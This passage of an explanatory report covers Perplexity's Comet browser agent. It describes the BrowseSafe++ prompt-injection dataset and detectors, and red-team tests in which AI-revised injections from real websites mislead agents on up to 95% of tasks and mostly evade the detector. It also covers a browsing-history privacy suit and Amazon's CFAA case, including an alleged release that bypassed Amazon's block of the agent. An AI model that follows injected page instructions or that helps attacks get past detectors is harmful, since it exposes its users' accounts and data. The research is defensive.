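In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues released a much larger dataset and new detectors in *BrowseSafe++*. The group includes Denis Yarats, a co-founder of Perplexity, and Polley, its security lead. Their dataset has 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of which contain injections found on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept each injection word for word, but masked personal information and rewrote the rest of the page.

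The real pages came from "a deployed browser agent", which the paper never identifies as Comet. Comet is the obvious candidate, given who wrote the paper, but Perplexity has other agents. It is also unclear from the paper whether Comet now runs the new detectors.

Each pair consists of two versions of the same page, one with the injection and one without, so the injection is the only difference a detector can learn from in training. If the attacks came mostly from forums and the harmless pages mostly from news sites, a detector could score well by learning to recognise forums.

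The detector gives each page a score, and training adjusts the detector to reduce two penalties, one for misclassifying either page and one for not scoring the attacked page far enough above its clean version. For the text detector, the second penalty is 0.75 × ln(1 + e^(0.5 − a + c)), where *a* is the attacked page's score and *c* is the clean page's. This penalty is about 0.64 when the attacked page scores 0.2 higher and about 0.06 when it scores 3 higher, so training pushes the two scores apart. In use, the detector reads a page in short overlapping sections and takes the highest score, so burying the injection in a long document doesn't help an attacker.

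Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on 9,175 pairs held out of training. Agents can read a page as HTML, Markdown (simplified text), an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) or a screenshot. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages that a detector wrongly flags, depends on which format the detector is given. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that one page in 1,000 carries an attack, because nobody has published the real rate.

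| What the detector reads | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | False alarms per real attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTML | 98% | 1.35% | About 13 |
| Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.77% | About 58 |
| Screenshot | 93% | 6.08% | About 61 |
| Markdown | 94% | 7.40% | About 74 |

If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, a detector that wrongly flags 1.35% of harmless pages will raise about 13 false alarms per 1,000 pages. Most of its alarms will therefore be false, even though it is right about 98% of the time. The new text detector still does much better than most general-purpose models at the same task. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of those models on the paper's combined score, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages.

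The researchers' data collection suggests that false alarms are common in practice too. The deployed agent's existing classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added other suspicious pages, removed duplicates and had three AI models vote on the rest, which left 58,036 with a genuine injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct.

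False alarms can stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. When Chen and colleagues blocked every page their detector flagged, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks with no attack fell from 98% to 91%. Perplexity could set a stricter threshold to block fewer harmless pages, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

A persistent attacker is the bigger problem. Chen and colleagues also tested seven general-purpose models as agents, without the detector, on 1,024 tasks. The injections from real websites succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks in their original form. The researchers then used AI to revise each failed attack based on what the agent had done, allowing up to 64 attempts. The average success rate rose to 78.79%, ranging from 31% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% against Kimi K2.

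The detector helped less than its accuracy on fixed attacks would suggest. It blocked about 95% of the pages with the original injections, but when the attacker had 64 attempts, it reduced the success rate against one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, only from 94% to 84%. Almost all the successful attacks had got past the detector. It did slow the attacker down, from an average of about 10 attempts to 17. None of these figures measures Comet, whose other defences might stop some of the attacks. But Comet is free to download, so attackers can study how it responds. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* did roughly this by recording the browser's traffic, which showed what the agent saw, what it clicked and how it made decisions.

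*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule out any type of attack, and that even a small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. Wang and colleagues' tool instead labels data with the site it came from and asks the user before the agent writes it to another site, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack. In tests on BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, it stopped every leak and added 2% to 6% to the running time. It would probably irritate Comet users, because carrying information between sites is a large part of the Assistant's job. People who see a warning on every task also soon stop reading the warnings.

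### The lawsuit over browsing history

The BrowseSafe++ dataset also raises a privacy question. Its real injections include 5,342 from shared documents and 651 from email pages. The researchers took care to remove personal details, but the dataset exists only because someone kept copies of pages that an agent read for its users. People who ask an agent to deal with an email may not expect the email to become research material.

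On 27 November 2026, two California users, Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, sued Perplexity in a federal court in northern California, alleging that Comet sends data when nobody has asked the Assistant for anything. They brought the case, *Libiran v. Perplexity AI*, as a proposed class action, which means they want to represent other Comet users as well. Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that the case is about whether Comet's setting for browsing-history access works.

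Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint. The plaintiffs say that Comet comes with extensions that install and update automatically. One allegedly monitors the active tab and passes each new page address to another, which sends it to Perplexity along with identifiers for the device and the visitor. The plaintiffs say this happens even with history access off, and stops in a tab only when the user starts a conversation with the Assistant there.

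If that is true, using the Assistant would stop this particular transmission, while people who never use it would have every address sent. A full address can reveal a lot because it often includes what someone typed into a search box. *Perplexity Sued Over Comet Browser 'Sending Browsing History' After Users Opted Out* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the apparent purpose was to suggest prompts in the Assistant's side panel, which the plaintiffs say they never opened. That would be more mundane than building advertising profiles, which Srinivas's earlier remarks about browsing data brought to mind, but it wouldn't explain why the setting didn't stop the transmission.

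No court has tested these allegations, and Faisal reported on 29 November that Perplexity had not yet responded. The technical claim should be fairly easy to check, since anyone with the right tools can record what a browser sends. It may be harder to settle what Perplexity promised the setting would do. Faisal says the switch is labelled "Comet Assistant", so Perplexity could argue that it controls only what the Assistant can look up, though users who turned it off to keep their browsing private would probably have understood it differently.

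## Amazon's lawsuit over shopping with Comet

Amazon sued Perplexity because Comet's Assistant shops in customers' Amazon accounts without telling Amazon that it is an AI. The suit came a year before Comet's users filed their own against Perplexity. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but a federal appeals court threw out that order in August 2026, ruling that the customer, not Perplexity, probably accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon has since amended its complaint.

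### Warnings, a block and an alleged workaround

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet existed. In November 2024 Perplexity was running a feature called Buy with Pro, which placed Amazon orders for subscribers through a small number of accounts that Perplexity managed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote that this violated Amazon Prime's terms and could make returns difficult. By his account, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

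Perplexity launched Comet eight months later without any such terms. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that on 4 August 2025 Amazon contacted Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, to insist that agents identify themselves. According to Kaba, Perplexity refused, Amazon then blocked the Assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet to bypass the block. On 31 October Kaba gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply.

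The argument centred on the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends to a website to identify the visiting software. Perplexity chose not to use one that would show when the Assistant was active, and Kaba accused it of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. That accusation is weaker than it sounds, because browsers built on Chromium, as Comet is, usually include Chrome's name in the string so that websites work properly. Amazon's better complaint is that it couldn't tell from the string when software had taken over from the customer.

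Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string after Amazon's block, and the appeals court did not resolve the question. If Amazon's account of the timing is right, a new release came within a day of the block, which looks deliberate.

Identifying the Assistant would probably have made Comet much less useful on Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms also restrict agents to the public parts of the site. Under those terms, a labelled Assistant could have compared prices but not reordered a supplement from the customer's account, and Amazon could have used the label to block it entirely.

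### Security, customer experience and advertising

Kaba raised security concerns in his letter as well as legal ones. He wrote that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe, and he cited press reports of the attacks that Brave, Guardio and LayerX had demonstrated. Perplexity replied in a blog post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that Comet stores logins only on the user's device. The two statements don't contradict each other, because terms of use often permit more data collection than the product carries out.

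Amazon also said that Comet made shopping worse because the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. It said the Assistant also didn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way, which can avoid a separate shipment.

Perplexity argued that Amazon was protecting its advertising, saying in the same post that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads". FindLaw reports that Amazon disputes this description. Perplexity also accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor", meaning a customer's right to have someone else do their shopping, Customer Experience Dive reported.

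Perplexity's comparison of the Assistant to hired help is weak, because a shop can turn away a customer's personal shopper. Its point about advertising is stronger, since someone who sends the Assistant to reorder a supplement may never look at a sponsored result. Amazon also launched AI agents of its own in 2025. Amazon may well be sincere about security, but it would have had a reason to block Comet even if the Assistant had been perfectly safe.

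### An injunction that never took effect

Amazon filed its complaint on 4 November 2025 in the federal court in San Francisco. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Amazon wrote that Perplexity's "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

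Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out while the case went on. To get one, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

Judge Maxine Chesney indicated at a hearing that the decision was close, then granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She delayed the injunction for a week so that Perplexity could appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March, the day the injunction was due to take effect,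 that the appeals court had put it on hold.

Perplexity filed its main brief on 1 April. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity argued that Amazon was unlikely to win, that Chesney had let this one question decide the others, and that she should have made Amazon post a bond. Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one judge at the 11 June hearing worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a decades-old fraud law.

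### Why the court ruled that the user enters Amazon's computers

On 4 August the three judges cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. To win its CFAA claim, Amazon would have to prove five things:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
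2. It did so without authorization, or went beyond the access it was allowed.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a protected computer, a category that includes computers used in interstate commerce.
5. The conduct caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, found that Amazon would probably fail on the first element and didn't consider the rest. The alleged disguise therefore didn't affect the result. It matters mainly to the second element, because someone who dodges a block knows that they aren't welcome. A court considers that element only if the defendant has accessed a computer.

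The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person, which legally includes a company, and held that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced. So the Assistant couldn't break the law itself, but Perplexity could have broken it by using the Assistant to access Amazon's computers.

Smith then turned to "access", which the Supreme Court defined in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. On the facts before the court, only the customer's browser contacted Amazon. Smith held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves count as entering Amazon's servers; the user had entered them, with the Assistant's help.

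Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without Apple being considered a visitor to the shop. The comparison favors Comet a little, since Safari doesn't choose what to buy.

Which computer contacts a site can't be the whole test of who has entered it. A criminal who hijacks someone's laptop and uses it to log in to their bank has surely entered the bank's computers, even though only the laptop contacts the bank. A Comet user, by contrast, has asked for the purchase. Smith left room for cases like the hijacking by not deciding whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entry.

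Neither side had a precedent that quite fit. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a company that gathered people's social media contacts in one place, ran a promotion that caused messages to go to its users' friends through Facebook. It continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable even though its users had consented. Smith answered that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused its analysis on authorization. The distinction is fair but thin. Smith writes that the cases differ "in several respects" but explains only this one.

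Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a browser extension recorded what Facebook sent to users during their normal browsing. The trial court found that the extension did not access Facebook's computers, because it only collected data that had already reached the user. Smith thought this didn't settle the matter either, since the Assistant navigates the site as well as reading it.

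Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the defendant. If Perplexity were illegally accessing Amazon, a customer who asked it to buy something might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution. This is probably the opinion's most persuasive argument, because it doesn't depend on the details of screenshots and servers.

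The California claim got much less attention. CDAFA covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to access it, and Amazon argued that this was broader than the federal law. Smith accepted that it might be, but held that the user was still the person accessing Amazon or causing the access. It isn't obvious that only the user causes the access, though, because Perplexity's servers choose the steps that lead the browser to request each page.

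### Amazon's evidence of harm

The court also thought Amazon had shown little harm. Losing customers or goodwill can justify an injunction, but Amazon's witnesses said only that the Assistant "may not" find the best price or delivery. Smith contrasted this with an earlier case in which US customs officers had detained goods that a company had already promised to new customers with large orders, so those customers would not get what they had ordered. A Comet user who gets a poor deal, however, chose to use the Assistant and may blame it instead of Amazon.

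Amazon's security evidence was also weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that the company had dealt with them. The court accepted that the Assistant might introduce some risk to Amazon, and it didn't find that Comet was safe. Most of the published attacks targeted users' email and personal data, so they are better evidence of danger to Comet's users than to Amazon.

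### If Perplexity's own servers contacted Amazon

Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in these two laws and to the facts in the record. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass. He added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

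A change in Comet's design could therefore change the result. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, as OpenAI did with Operator, the same request for a supplement would lead a Perplexity server to log in to the customer's Amazon account, open the order history and pay. A Perplexity computer would then be requesting the pages, and Amazon's data would reach Perplexity before it reached the customer.

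Perplexity would find it much harder to deny entering Amazon's system. Under *Power Ventures*, the customer's permission would not be enough once Amazon had sent its letter, and Chesney has already accepted that Amazon spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet. Perplexity could reply that it had only lent the customer a computer, and that someone who visits Amazon from a borrowed computer is still the visitor. That argument might work for a plain remote browser, but it is less convincing when Perplexity's models also choose what to click. Buy with Pro would be even harder to defend because it used Perplexity's own Amazon accounts.

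The two designs would differ little for Amazon, because the Assistant would choose the same products and skip the same ads in both. The change may not be entirely hypothetical, since Comet's browser control now reportedly requires credits for Computer, Perplexity's cloud agent. A court would want to know whether the browsing itself has moved to Perplexity's servers, which the credit requirement doesn't prove.

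### Reactions and Amazon's second attempt

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose technical description of Comet the court quoted, called the ruling right "as both a legal and technical matter". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, had filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union. *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, the institute's summary of that brief, warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. The worry is reasonable, because reporters and academics also use software to study websites against the owners' wishes.

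McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalled describing Chesney's order as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. That seems harsh, because although the order was short, Chesney had a Ninth Circuit precedent in which a company lost after ignoring a letter much like Amazon's.

The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for publishers, supported Amazon. Its brief argued that Perplexity itself accesses the websites its agent visits, and that news organisations need to control access to their work to stay in business. The ruling makes that control harder. Smith's reasoning suggests that if a subscriber asks the Assistant to read a paywalled article, the subscriber is the visitor, and the publisher would struggle to sue Perplexity for hacking. Comet Plus was meant to pay publishers for such visits, but only those that had joined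 it.

The National Retail Federation also filed a brief, though Smith doesn't discuss its arguments. In August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. According to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon argued that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" and that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September.

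The court considered only two statutes and one design, and only at a preliminary stage, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agents that no statute lets them bar. The court also did not order Amazon to let agents in. On 20 September Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, much as it had with Comet.

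The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with its own servers' activity. If the disputed statement is that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the new complaint challenges the factual basis of the August ruling.

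A contract claim would avoid the argument over who enters a computer, but Amazon's Conditions of Use are an agreement with its customers, and suing customers for using Comet would be unattractive. To hold Perplexity to a contract, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had agreed to one. An obvious candidate is the promise Amazon says Perplexity made in November 2024 to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had reached terms.
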